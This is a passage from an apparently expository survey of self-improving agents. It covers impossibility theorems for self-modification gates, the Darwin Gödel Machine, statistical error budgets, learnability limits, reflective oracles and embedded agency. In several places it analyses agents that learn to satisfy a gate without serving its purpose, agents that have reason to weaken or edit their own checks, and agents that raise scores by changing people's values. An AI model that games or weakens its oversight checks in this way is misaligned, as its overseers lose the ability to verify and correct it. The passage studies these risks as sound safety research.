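completeness:  if J(q) > J(p)  then  V(p, q) = 1
```

A sound gate never approves a patch that fails to improve on the present program, and a complete gate never turns away a patch that does improve on it. Moser and colleagues prove that no certifier is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and let q be this program:

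```
q(0):
    if V(p, my own text) = 1:  output 0
    else:                      output 1
```

Since V always halts, q does too, and V must either approve or reject q. If V approves q, then q outputs 0 and scores no better than p, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and improves on p, so V is incomplete.

The robot's version of q is a patch that contains a copy of the robot's own gate. The patch idles if the gate would approve it and delivers parcels if the gate would reject it. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some programs score higher than others, so it covers expected deliveries over a year as well as a single output.

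The robot is unlikely to receive exactly this patch. Moser and colleagues present it as the extreme form of a familiar problem, in which a proposer learns to satisfy the gate instead of serving the gate's purpose. A proposer can learn to predict the gate's decisions by querying it, seeing which earlier proposals it accepted, or reading its reviews.

### Searching, tossing coins and hiding the gate

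Requiring a correct verdict on every patch may be too strict. The robot needs only one good patch, so it could look through a list of proposals and install one that it knows to be better. Moser and colleagues have a program generate an endless list and let the searcher S read that program's code. S must always halt and return either a proposal from the list or "none". It is *sound* if every proposal it returns is an improvement. It is *weakly complete* if it returns a proposal whenever the list contains an improvement.

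No searcher S can both pick only improvements and always return a program when the list contains an improvement. S fails on a list that begins with a program q and then repeats the present program p forever. When q runs, it computes S's choice from this list and outputs 0 if that choice is q and 1 otherwise. If S picks q, then q is no improvement and S is unsound. If S doesn't pick q, then q is an improvement, so S has to return something. The only other program on the list is p, which is no better than itself, so S is unsound in this case too.

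Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose V may toss coins, and its verdict on each pair is wrong with probability at most 1/3. V halts however the coins fall, so each pair has only finitely many possible sequences of tosses. A deterministic program can run V on each sequence, add up the exact probability of approval, and approve when it is at least 1/2. That program would never make a mistake, which the theorem rules out.

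Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to write, but the candidate still exists. The theorems don't cover a gate that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always halts with an answer. This doesn't prove that people judge successors well, since someone reading ten thousand lines of `new_code` can miss the line about the canal.

### What a time limit restores, and what it hides

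The impossibility does not apply if the gate scores only behavior observable within fixed limits. Let a program's bounded score be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. Moser and colleagues describe a searcher that takes the first B proposals, allows a fixed time to generate each one, and runs each for up to T steps. It returns the first proposal with a higher bounded score than p. Every stage has a time limit, so the search always ends, and it finds an improvement in the bounded score if any proposal generated in time offers one.

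The candidate that defeated S is harmless here. It has to run the whole search inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0. For this protection to work, the gate must run longer than any candidate it judges. With a limit of a million steps per stage and a hundred proposals, the search may take 201 million steps.

The guarantee is only about the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the bounded score and lowers the true one. With six tasks, it looks like this:

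| Round | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow task fast and gives up another slow task altogether. The gate measures the gain but not the loss, because it had already stopped monitoring. This happens even though the programs in the chain don't consult the gate and nobody is trying to fool it. The gate makes no mistake by its own measure, unlike the agents in Tětek and colleagues' paper, whose small errors of choice grew from one successor to the next.

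A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest using the same limit each round for speed and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. It is an open question how quickly the true score can fall when the proposals adapt to that schedule.

### What the result adds to Rice's theorem

Moser and colleagues say that their mathematical tools are old. For a fixed p, whether q is better than p depends only on what q computes, so Rice's theorem already rules out a perfect certifier. They claim to add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, a proof that searching is also impossible, and an account of the limits under which the guarantees hold again.

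The explicit candidate seems the least novel of these, since a standard proof of Rice's theorem uses the recursion theorem to build the same kind of program. The result about searching goes further than Rice's theorem, which is about sorting all programs correctly. It covers a searcher that has to find only one good proposal and may read the code that generates the list.

These worst-case impossibility results rule out a gate that works for every program, but the robot may never encounter a program on which its own gate fails.

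### Cautious gates and restricted successors

Soundness is easy if completeness doesn't matter, because a gate that rejects everything is sound. A more useful cautious gate approves q only if q comes with a proof that J(q) > J(p), which the gate checks by fixed rules. Checking a finished proof takes finite time, so the gate always halts, and it is sound as long as its rules are. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has such a gate.

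Moser and colleagues show that such a gate must miss infinitely many improvements. Running q is enough to confirm that it outputs 1. But confirming that p scores 0 may require a proof that p never halts, and no sound set of rules can prove this for every p that never halts. If one could, running p while searching for such a proof would solve the halting problem. The robot may still prefer a cautious gate, since it would lose a few deliveries by missing an improvement but could lose everything by accepting a bad patch.

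The robot can also refuse to consider arbitrary programs. If a patch may replace only the list of streets in the delivery round, `decide` can calculate what the new list will do. Moser and colleagues mention restricted update languages like this one, proposals that cannot depend on the gate, and gates with more computing power than the proposer. They leave open which restriction restores which guarantee.

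Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, works out a case in which a few tests give complete certainty. An agent learns a yes-or-no rule about whole numbers by asking a teacher, and must determine when it no longer needs the teacher. It knows in advance that the rule depends on some of a number's last three binary digits, and that the answer is yes if an odd number of those digits are 1.

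Suppose the teacher's rule uses the last two digits. The agent asks about 3, 5 and 6 and receives no, yes and yes. A rule that uses only the third digit from the end gives the same answers, yet the two rules disagree about the number 1. The question about 6 was redundant because its answer always follows from the answers about 3 and 5. If the agent asks about 1 instead, only one rule fits, so the agent is certain of the answer for every whole number.

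Designers could make a successor easy to check in this way by writing it so that it must belong to a small known family. Lu proves that no algorithm can supply this kind of knowledge for arbitrary programs. If two programs always halt and are known to differ, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reveal an input on which they differ. If they might compute the same function, the search may never end, and no algorithm can always return a set of test inputs that would expose any difference. Consulting a source of answers A may let an agent solve more problems, but programs that consult A still cannot solve the halting problem for programs that consult A.

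### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A successor written in ordinary code rarely comes with a proof or belongs to a small known family, so in practice people test it. If `new_code` would fail on 1% of days, it would pass a test of 300 randomly chosen days with probability 0.05. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that it fails on less than 1% of days. But this reasoning requires later days to resemble the tested ones and the program to behave the same way outside the test as in it.

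*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a self-modifying system that relies on tests throughout. Its agents write software, and each consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and working procedure. The agents can rewrite that code, but the language model stays fixed.

The system keeps an archive that starts with one agent. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent receives its test results and a proposal for a new feature based on them, then edits its own code to add the feature. The child first attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, and promising children go on to 60 tasks and sometimes 200. The archive keeps weaker agents too, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better agent later.

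After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, while the original agent solved 20 per cent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. Some of the improvement carried over to new conditions. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, and its SWE-bench score rose to 59.5 per cent when a newer language model replaced the one it had evolved with.

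These transfer tests are the best evidence about behaviour outside the selection process, though they are still short programming tasks. The SWE-bench scores also have weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues say the benchmark was probably in language models' training data. Their figures also come from only part of the benchmark, so *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes them as results on a staged subset.

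The system also assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state, that a higher benchmark score indicates a better programmer and that a better programmer is better at improving itself. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, checked the system's public logs for signs of this. The system usually bases an edit on one of the parent's failed tasks, picked at random, so the rate at which edits repair that task can be compared with the rate at which they repair the parent's other failures. Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with about 16 expected by chance.

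A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about seven tasks and broke about six. Better parent agents did not make detectably better edits. In simulations where the average edit had no effect, selection alone raised the best score to about 51 per cent, close to the real result. These simulations use figures from the same runs, so they show only that luck and selection could explain the rise. The logs also give some support for self-editing, since 49 per cent of attempts on SWE-bench produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every edit.

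### Scoring an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score may also be a poor guide to what its successors will achieve. Suppose one agent solves 50 per cent of the tasks and its two immediate successors solve 45 and 40 per cent, while another agent solves 40 per cent and its successors solve 55 and 60. A search that ranks agents only by their own scores will favour the first, although the second has better successors.

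*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a measure that combines the scores of an agent's descendants. Its system uses estimates of this measure to decide which agent to modify next. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the measure's true value would be enough to reproduce the choices of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

The true value is hard to determine because it depends on descendants that don't exist yet. The system has to estimate it from those it has already built, which assumes that later members of a family will resemble earlier ones. The scores also still come from benchmarks. If two robots and all their descendants deliver equally well in every test, their families will score the same even if only one contains a line about the canal.

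### A budget for wrong approvals

Repeated testing creates a problem that a single test doesn't have. Suppose the robot tests 40 useless patches, and each has an independent 0.05 chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is about 0.87. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, deal with this by fixing an error budget δ for the system's whole life and spending part of it on each attempt. One possible schedule is

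```
α_k = δ / ( k × (k + 1) )
```

where α_k is the highest permitted chance that attempt k approves a useless or harmful patch. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 0.025, the second about 0.0083 and the tenth about 0.00045. However many attempts there are, these terms never add up to more than δ. The chance of ever approving a patch that isn't an improvement is therefore at most 0.05.

The system must fix the candidate and the scoring rule before it sees the test data, and failed attempts use up their share of the budget. In one image-recognition experiment, Wu and colleagues compared each candidate with its parent on 25,000 random draws from a pool of images. Only the first candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only its parent on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. The next candidate had looked slightly better than its parent during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost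 405, so the system kept the parent. The current version of the paper treats the earlier and longer learning runs as exploratory only.

The error budget makes good patches harder to approve over time. In one calculation, a candidate with a fixed real advantage passes with probability 0.29 when the permitted error is 0.05, but below 0.05 at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt. The budget isn't always worth this drawback. In 76.5 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs, a quick screening test alone let through at least one change that was not an improvement. The full method let no such changes through, but neither did a method that used fewer resources and tested each change separately at the 0.05 level.

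The guarantee assumes that the test cases come from the same distribution as the cases that matter, and that the utility function stays fixed. It also applies only to the average score, and Wu and colleagues point out that it puts no limit on rare catastrophes. Each case scores between 0 and 1, so a patch that gains 0.01 on most days but drives into the canal once in 10,000 days would count as an improvement.

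### When self-modification defeats learning

Even a real improvement on the available data can leave an agent less able to learn. Suppose the robot uses the sign of a polynomial to predict from one measurement whether a street will be passable. A straight line, which is a polynomial of degree 1, cannot match every pattern of yes and no on three different measurements. A polynomial of degree 9 can match every pattern on any ten different measurements, so a perfect fit to ten streets is no evidence that it will be right about the eleventh. The *VC dimension* of a family of rules measures this flexibility as the largest number of cases that the family can label in every possible way. For these polynomials, it is one more than the degree.

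In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) group all the rules an agent could reach by modifying itself into one family. They call the family learnable if a fixed number of examples, however they are distributed, is enough to find a rule that is probably close to the best in the family. They prove that this holds exactly when the family's VC dimension is finite. If an agent raises the degree of its polynomial rules whenever this improves its fit, the family's VC dimension may be infinite, even though each step looked sensible.

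Limiting each successor separately isn't enough. Even if each one follows a single fixed rule and so has no flexibility, an endless series of them with different rules may together be able to fit anything.

Wang and colleagues propose a gate that approves a new rule only if it beats the old one on separate validation data by more than the possible measurement error plus a margin τ, and only if it belongs to a family whose size the designers limited in advance. With high probability, each approved change then lowers the true error rate by at least τ, which limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 0.30, the best possible rule has an error of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the gate can approve at most ten changes.

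The proof assumes that every case, tested or not, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. This is a strong assumption for a robot whose successor program may take it down streets the old program never used.

The proof also assumes that the gate doesn't change. An agent that can edit its gate may have a reason to weaken it, because a looser gate approves changes that raise the agent's measured utility. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to the gate to preserve the limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Wu and colleagues put the tests and the record of the error budget where no candidate can reach them. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not alter its archive or its choice of parents, but according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can also edit the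 procedure that produces its modifications. The robot's `install` overwrites all of `decide`, so if the gate is part of `decide`, it can check `new_code` but will be gone before `new_code` installs anything else.

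## World models that contain the agent itself

After `install` overwrites the gate, the robot's behaviour next month depends on code that `decide` no longer controls. A model of next month therefore has to treat the robot's program as something that events can change. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, has no such model because it assumes its own policy is fixed.

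*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's circuits and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its own actions instead of predicting them, so a robot that worked like AIXI would keep going back into the same irradiated room, planning each time to behave properly.

### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

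AIXI's list of hypotheses can't include a world that contains AIXI, because every hypothesis is a computer program and no program can do what AIXI does. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. If a program could learn to predict any sequence of bits that a program can generate, a second program could run that predictor on the bits so far and output whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor would then never give the correct next bit a probability above one half. AIXI's predictor does learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate, so it can't be a program.

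Some uncomputable questions are still *limit-computable*, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, though we may never know when it has settled. The halting problem is limit-computable because a program can guess that another program never halts, run it, and change the guess if it stops. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even limit-computable, although a version that comes within a small margin of the best expected reward is limit-computable.

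An agent's hypotheses contain a *grain of truth* if they give the true world a probability above zero. Most guarantees that an agent will learn to predict its world depend on this condition. AIXI does not meet this condition in any world that contains another AIXI or depends on AIXI's own later choices. *Embedded Agency* lists possible consequences, such as beliefs that swing back and forth forever.

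An obvious repair is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result *joint AIXI*. They consider a world that returns each action as the next percept. Even here, there is a sequence of actions for which joint AIXI's predictor never reliably learns the rule. The sequence is an uncomputable worst case, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add to 1 restores learning in worlds without randomness.

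### Two programs that simulate each other

Suppose `new_code` begins by running `decide` on the question of whether to install `new_code`, to check that `decide` would approve. If `decide` runs `new_code` to forecast what it will do, `new_code` runs `decide` on the same question that `decide` is already trying to answer. That second run of `decide` runs `new_code` again, and neither program ever finishes.

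More computing power doesn't solve this. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time and access to each other's code. If the first shows heads and the second predicts this, the second shows tails. But if the first predicts that, it shows tails too. If each program makes a definite choice, they can't both predict each other correctly and play to win.

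A device that solves the halting problem would not help either, because it can't predict programs that consult it. A stronger device could predict those, but not programs that consult the stronger device, and so on up an endless hierarchy.

### Replacing the regress with a fixed point

We can also find a forecast that affects its own subject by solving an equation. Suppose the robot reads a forecast that it will take the high street with probability p, and then takes it with probability 0.9 − 0.5p. If we start with a forecast of 0 and keep replacing the forecast with the robot's reaction to it, we get 0.9, 0.45, 0.675 and so on without end. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.5p gives 0.6, and a forecast of 0.6 is still correct after the robot reads it. A value that a rule leaves unchanged is called a *fixed point* of the rule.

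A program that does the opposite of what the forecast calls more likely seems to have no fixed point, because its behaviour jumps from one extreme to the other at p = 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues fill this gap with a *reflective oracle*. This is an idealised device O that takes a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability p. It answers whether M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. M may toss coins and may itself consult O. The oracle must satisfy two conditions:

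```
if  P( M() = 1 ) > p   then  O(M, p) = 1
if  P( M() = 1 ) < p   then  O(M, p) = 0
```

If the two probabilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Each answer is independent of the others, even when the question is the same.

Now take a program that asks about its own output and returns the opposite:

```
contrary():
    return 1 − O(contrary, 0.5)
```

If `contrary` returned 1 with a probability above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1, and `contrary` would always return 0. If the probability were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0, and `contrary` would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The oracle can then randomise, and it must answer 1 half the time for `contrary` to return 1 with that probability. If we replace 0.5 with 0.8 in the code, then by the same argument the program returns 1 with probability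 0.8, and the oracle answers 1 only 20 per cent of the time.

A program can estimate its own output probability as closely as it likes by asking the oracle about different values of p. Ten questions narrow it down to a range of about 0.001. But the program can't use the answers to find out that the probability is exactly 0.5, which it would need to know to contradict the oracle.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

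Fallenstein and colleagues prove that there is an oracle that meets these conditions for every program at once. Picture an infinite table. For each program M, it contains a guess at the probability that M returns 1, and for each question (M, p), it contains a guess at the probability that the oracle answers 1. The proof then revises the table:

1. Revise each program's entry by looking one step ahead. If the program has halted, the new entry is its output. If its next step is an ordinary one, the new entry is the old entry for the program in its next state. If the next step is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, the new entry is an average over the possible next states. For a question, the table's own guess about the oracle supplies the weights.
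2. Revise each oracle entry to 1 if the old entry for M is above p, and to 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, allow any number from 0 to 1.
3. Because of these ties, a table may have many permitted revisions. Any average of two permitted revisions is also permitted. If a series of tables and a series of their revisions both converge, the second limit is a permitted revision of the first.
4. These properties allow Fallenstein and colleagues to apply a general version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. It guarantees that some table is one of its own permitted revisions. The oracle entries in that table describe a reflective oracle.

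The proof doesn't show how to find the table. But some reflective oracles are known to be limit-computable, which makes them easier to approximate than AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on this earlier limit-computability result.

The oracle doesn't solve the halting problem. If a program loops forever, its entry in the table only has to equal the entry for its next state, which also loops forever, so any number satisfies this condition. If `new_code` hangs, the oracle will still give `decide` a forecast, but it may be meaningless.

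There can also be more than one reflective oracle. For example, a program `agree` could return O(agree, 0.5), which is whichever output the oracle reports as more likely. Depending on the reflective oracle, `agree` returns 1 always, never or exactly half the time. If `decide` and `new_code` consulted different oracles, `decide` could assign probability 1 to `agree` returning 1, and `new_code` could run it and get 0. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it's hard to justify assuming that all the players in a game share an oracle, but they find the assumption more sensible for a single agent predicting itself.

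### A patch that reacts to the decision to install it

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that chooses between two actions, 0 and 1. Let W(a) be a program that simulates the world with the agent's output replaced by a, and let u score the result between 0 and 1. Then

```
E()     = 1 with probability ( u(W(1)) − u(W(0)) + 1 ) / 2, otherwise 0
agent() = O(E, 0.5)
```

E returns 1 more than half the time exactly when action 1 has the higher expected score, so the oracle's answer is always a best action. For the robot, let 0 mean recharging, worth 0.81, and 1 mean delivering at once, worth 0.6. E then returns 1 with probability 0.395, so the oracle answers 0 and the robot recharges. The robot never has to run the simulation to the end. The simulated world may also contain other agents that consult the same oracle. When such agents interact, they play a *Nash equilibrium*,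 a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

This agent can also evaluate a patch designed to outguess it. Suppose declining the patch is worth 8 points. After installation, `new_code` queries the oracle about whether `decide` was more likely than not to install it. It idles for 0 points if the answer is yes, and delivers faster than before for 10 points if the answer is no.

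If `decide` were more likely to install the patch than to decline it, `new_code` would idle and `decide` should always decline. If `decide` were less likely to install it, `new_code` would deliver and `decide` should always install. So `decide` installs with probability 0.5. It randomises only if both options are worth the same, so the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2, which makes installing worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. Direct simulation would never end, but the oracle gives a consistent forecast, in which the robot gains nothing on average by installing the patch.

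*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses the same device to define an AIXI-like agent that can reason about worlds containing equally powerful agents. Its hypotheses are programs that may consult the oracle, and the agent is itself such a program. It still has unlimited computing power, so faster code would not help it. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent, but they note that this unlimited power makes it unclear how the agent would treat self-improvement.

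### The five-and-ten problem

The agent above replaces its own output in the simulation with each possible action. An agent could instead reason from its own source code to what would happen if it took each action. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant show how this can fail even when an agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

```
agent():
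    search for a long time for a proof, for some x greater than y, that
        "if agent() = 5 then world() = x, and if agent() = 10 then world() = y"
    if there is one:  return 5
    otherwise:        return 10

world():
    return agent()
```

The agent takes 5 only if it can prove that 5 is better. Since the world pays out whatever the agent takes, we would expect it to find no such proof and take 10. Yet if it searches for long enough, it always takes 5. Let P be the sentence "if agent() = 5 then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then world() = 0". The second half looks false, because taking 10 should pay 10. The argument goes as follows:

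1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof that 5 is better, and returns 5.
2. The world returns whatever the agent returns, so it returns 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
3. The agent doesn't return 10. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is also true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own formal theory can carry out these steps, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
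5. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

The proof of P must also be short enough for the agent to find in time, so the search has to be long. Demski and Garrabrant call this proof a *spurious proof*. P contains no logical error, but it's useless as advice, because "taking 10 leads to 0" is true only because the agent never takes 10. The agent can't learn its mistake from experience either, since it never sees what happens when it takes the larger bill.

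### Proposed repairs

The program above takes 5 as soon as it finds a proof, but removing this asymmetry may not be enough in a complicated world. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof about what both actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better one. In this simple world it would quickly prove that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10, and take 10. But as the world becomes harder to predict, legitimate proofs get longer while spurious ones barely do, so the agent may find a spurious proof first.

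Another proposal is to make the agent uncertain about its action, since it can't be sure that its hardware works. But if it is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still accept the spurious argument within that 95 per cent. Uncertainty also doesn't guarantee sensible predictions about unlikely actions. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that nearly always takes the left path. It reasons that it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case many other things would go wrong too. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

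*Epsilon-exploration* makes the agent take each action occasionally. In one version, the agent takes a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. The agent would sometimes pick up the ten-dollar bill and see that it is worth ten dollars. The exploration has to be unpredictable, or the agent could treat exploration as a special case and ignore what it learned.

An action may have different consequences when an agent takes it unpredictably than when it takes it predictably. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because nobody could have predicted it. If the agent learned from this that stealing is profitable and adopted it as a policy, the interviewer would see the policy in the code and refuse to hire it.

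The reflective-oracle agent avoids spurious proofs by replacing its own output in a simulation, so W(10) has a value even if the agent never takes 10. This requires someone to have already marked which part of the world is the agent's output. Demski and Garrabrant argue that most of the difficulty is in dividing the world into an agent and everything else. It is also unclear what to replace when the world contains a second copy of the agent, or a good prediction of it.

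### Predicting the successor and choosing to install it

A spurious conditional concerns an action the agent rejects, and `decide` doesn't choose among `new_code`'s actions. `decide` can run `new_code` on an imagined history in which `new_code` was installed, and the result doesn't depend on whether `decide` ever installs it.

`decide` may detect a mistake that its successor can't. Suppose `new_code` is the agent that takes five dollars. `decide` can predict that `new_code` will take 5 and compare it with a one-line program that takes 10. Like the designer, `decide` can then try different agents in the problem from outside it.

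The difficulty returns when `decide` chooses whether to install the patch, because that is its own act. Suppose declining is worth 8 and installing a good patch is worth 10, and `decide` searches for proofs and declines if it can prove that declining is better. The same argument from Löb's theorem applies to the sentence "if `decide` declines, the day is worth 8, and if it installs, the day is worth 0". `decide` would decline the good patch because it proved that installing would make the day worth 0, a conditional that is true only because `decide` declines.

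The present program can avoid the regress and the five-and-ten problem by calculating what `new_code` returns on the imagined history and scoring the result, without trying to prove anything about its own choice. This works as long as `new_code` doesn't run `decide` or respond to a prediction of it. If it does, the successor's act depends on the present program's choice, and either problem can appear again.

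### Learning what one will do

An agent could also learn about its later actions from experience, as it learns about traffic. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that does this. It has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about the policy it is following. Each time it acts, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted the action. Write ξ for its averaged belief about percepts, ζ for its averaged belief about its own actions, and r for the reward in a percept. Then

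```
Q(h, a) = Σ over e of  ξ(e | h, a) ×
          ( r + γ × Σ over b of  ζ(b | h a e) × Q(h a e, b) )
```

where b is the agent's next action. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q. AIXI has a maximum over b in place of ζ.

Suppose the delivery robot assigns probability w to making the long round if it has a full battery. Recharging is then worth 0.45 + 0.36w, and delivering at once is worth 0.6, so the robot delivers at once if w is below about 0.42. It then never has a full battery, so it never finds out that it would have made the long round.

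Wyeth describes a similar case, which he calls *sink or swim*. An agent wants to reach another island and is an excellent swimmer. But once in the water it could choose to sink, and if it isn't sure that it will choose to swim, it may never jump in.

Catt and colleagues claim to prove that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Wyeth and colleagues find gaps in the argument. The proof requires Self-AIXI to include its own policy among its hypotheses, and the original paper gives no example in which it does. Wyeth and colleagues supply one by letting the policies consult a reflective oracle. The proof also assumes that the agent knows how it would behave after actions it hasn't taken. Nobody has shown that any combination of policies and environments satisfies this assumption, and Wyeth thinks it more or less amounts to the conclusion.

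Wyeth's own agent predicts actions and percepts as a single sequence, as joint AIXI does, but it uses a reflective oracle, so its hypotheses include the sequence it produces. It takes the action that would lead it to expect the most future reward. This makes it an *evidential* agent, one that values an action by what taking it would indicate, including things the action doesn't cause. Because it predicts its later actions, it can learn that it behaves badly in radioactive rooms and stay out of them.

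Wyeth proposed a theorem that this agent would be almost optimal in a world without randomness if it were nearly certain that it would keep choosing in the same way. He has since marked the proof as broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated. His agent never gives a possible history a probability of exactly zero, so it never has to divide by zero when it considers an action it is sure to reject. It is an open question what the agent would do after reading its own source code, when some of these probabilities become tiny.

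Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, has an agent learn the value of its actions without predicting the later actions at all. His starting point is that an agent with limited resources can't work out what it would compute with more. The agent looks back at each past step and calculates how well things went from there:

```
value of step i = ( u_i + γ × u_(i+1) + … + γ^(t−i) × u_t ) / ( 1 − γ^(t−i+1) )
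```

Here t is the present step and u_i is the score at step i. The denominator scales up the total to what an endless run at the same standard would give. With γ = 0.9, three days that score 0, 1 and 1 give a value of about 6.3 out of a possible 10. The agent adds these values to its history and finds the program that best explains the whole record, with a preference for short programs. It then uses that program to predict the value of each possible next action. In Hibbard's example, the agent could learn how a chess program's strength relates to how far ahead it searches. We can use this relation to predict the strength of an improved program before anyone has built it.

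Hibbard also considers agents whose scores come from people's values, since such an agent could raise its scores by changing what people value. If the agent used people's values from a fixed date, and its program regularly moved that date forward, it would have a reason to delete the rule that moves the date. Hibbard instead uses current values, and assigns zero value to past actions that raised the scores by changing people's values. He admits that it is hard to imagine a proof that the agent would then avoid such actions, because this depends on how well its model generalises.

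### Past behaviour as evidence about a replaced program

Suppose one of these agents has delivered parcels for a thousand days and is now considering `install(new_code)` for the first time. It has two hypotheses about itself. The first is that it delivers every day, whether or not it installs the new code. The second is that it delivers until it installs the new code and then idles. Both predicted all thousand deliveries, so Bayesian updating multiplied their weights by the same amount each day, and if the first was three times as likely as the second at the start, it is still three times as likely now.

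This problem remains even if the predictor has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true hypothesis some probability at the start. *Embedded Agency* describes a general bound on how much worse a Bayesian predictor can do than any one of its hypotheses. If the true hypothesis starts with a probability of 1/1024, the predictor's total loss over all time is at most ten bits, where losing one bit means giving what happens half as much probability as the true hypothesis did. But the predictor can lose all ten bits on a single day, and converging afterwards doesn't help if that first mistake is irreversible. The robot might predict almost perfectly for a thousand days and still give idling a probability of 1/1024 on the morning after installation, when it will certainly idle.

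Self-AIXI's forecast after `install` is therefore a weighted average over policies that give the same past actions, and it depends heavily on the initial weights. The forecast can improve if some of the policies use the patch's text. The policy "after an installation, do whatever the installed text returns" makes a definite prediction about `new_code` once that text is in the history. Past behaviour supports this policy only if the robot has installed other programs before.

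Wyeth's agent faces the same difficulty with its first patch. After several patches, it can learn that it tends to stand still after updates from a certain supplier, just as it can learn about radioactive rooms. Hibbard's agent would predict the value of installing the patch but not what the robot would do afterward. If three earlier patches raised its value, it may expect the idler to do the same, unless its model has found a feature that separates good patches from bad ones. Because Hibbard assumes nothing about the agent's future form, the agent can consider any upgrade, but it also has no special reason to check what the upgraded program does.

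The robot can get evidence from other robots that it can't get from its own past. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. Such an agent's beliefs about itself and the world are coupled, so it can learn about other agents from its own actions and about itself from theirs. Meulemans and colleagues justify this coupling with the usual preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar robots has a shorter description than one with two unrelated robots, because one program can describe both similar robots.

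Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.1 to the patch making all robots of its model idle, which would give it a score of 0. Otherwise, it expects the patch to raise its score from 8 to 10. The expected score from installing is 9, so it is ready to install. Then it sees a neighbour's robot of the same model standing still after installing the patch. If robots with a harmless patch stand still 5 per cent of the time for other reasons, the probability that the patch is bad rises to about 0.69. The expected score from installing falls to about 3.1, so the robot declines.

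Self-AIXI treats the neighbour's behaviour as a percept, so seeing it changes the weights of hypotheses about the environment but not of hypotheses about the robot's own policy. Self-AIXI could still use the sighting if one of its policies were to behave, after a patch, as similar robots did. Wyeth argues that when both kinds of agent use a reflective oracle, the probabilities they give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. The coupling then affects what the agent expects before it has much evidence, and it has little when it considers its first patch.

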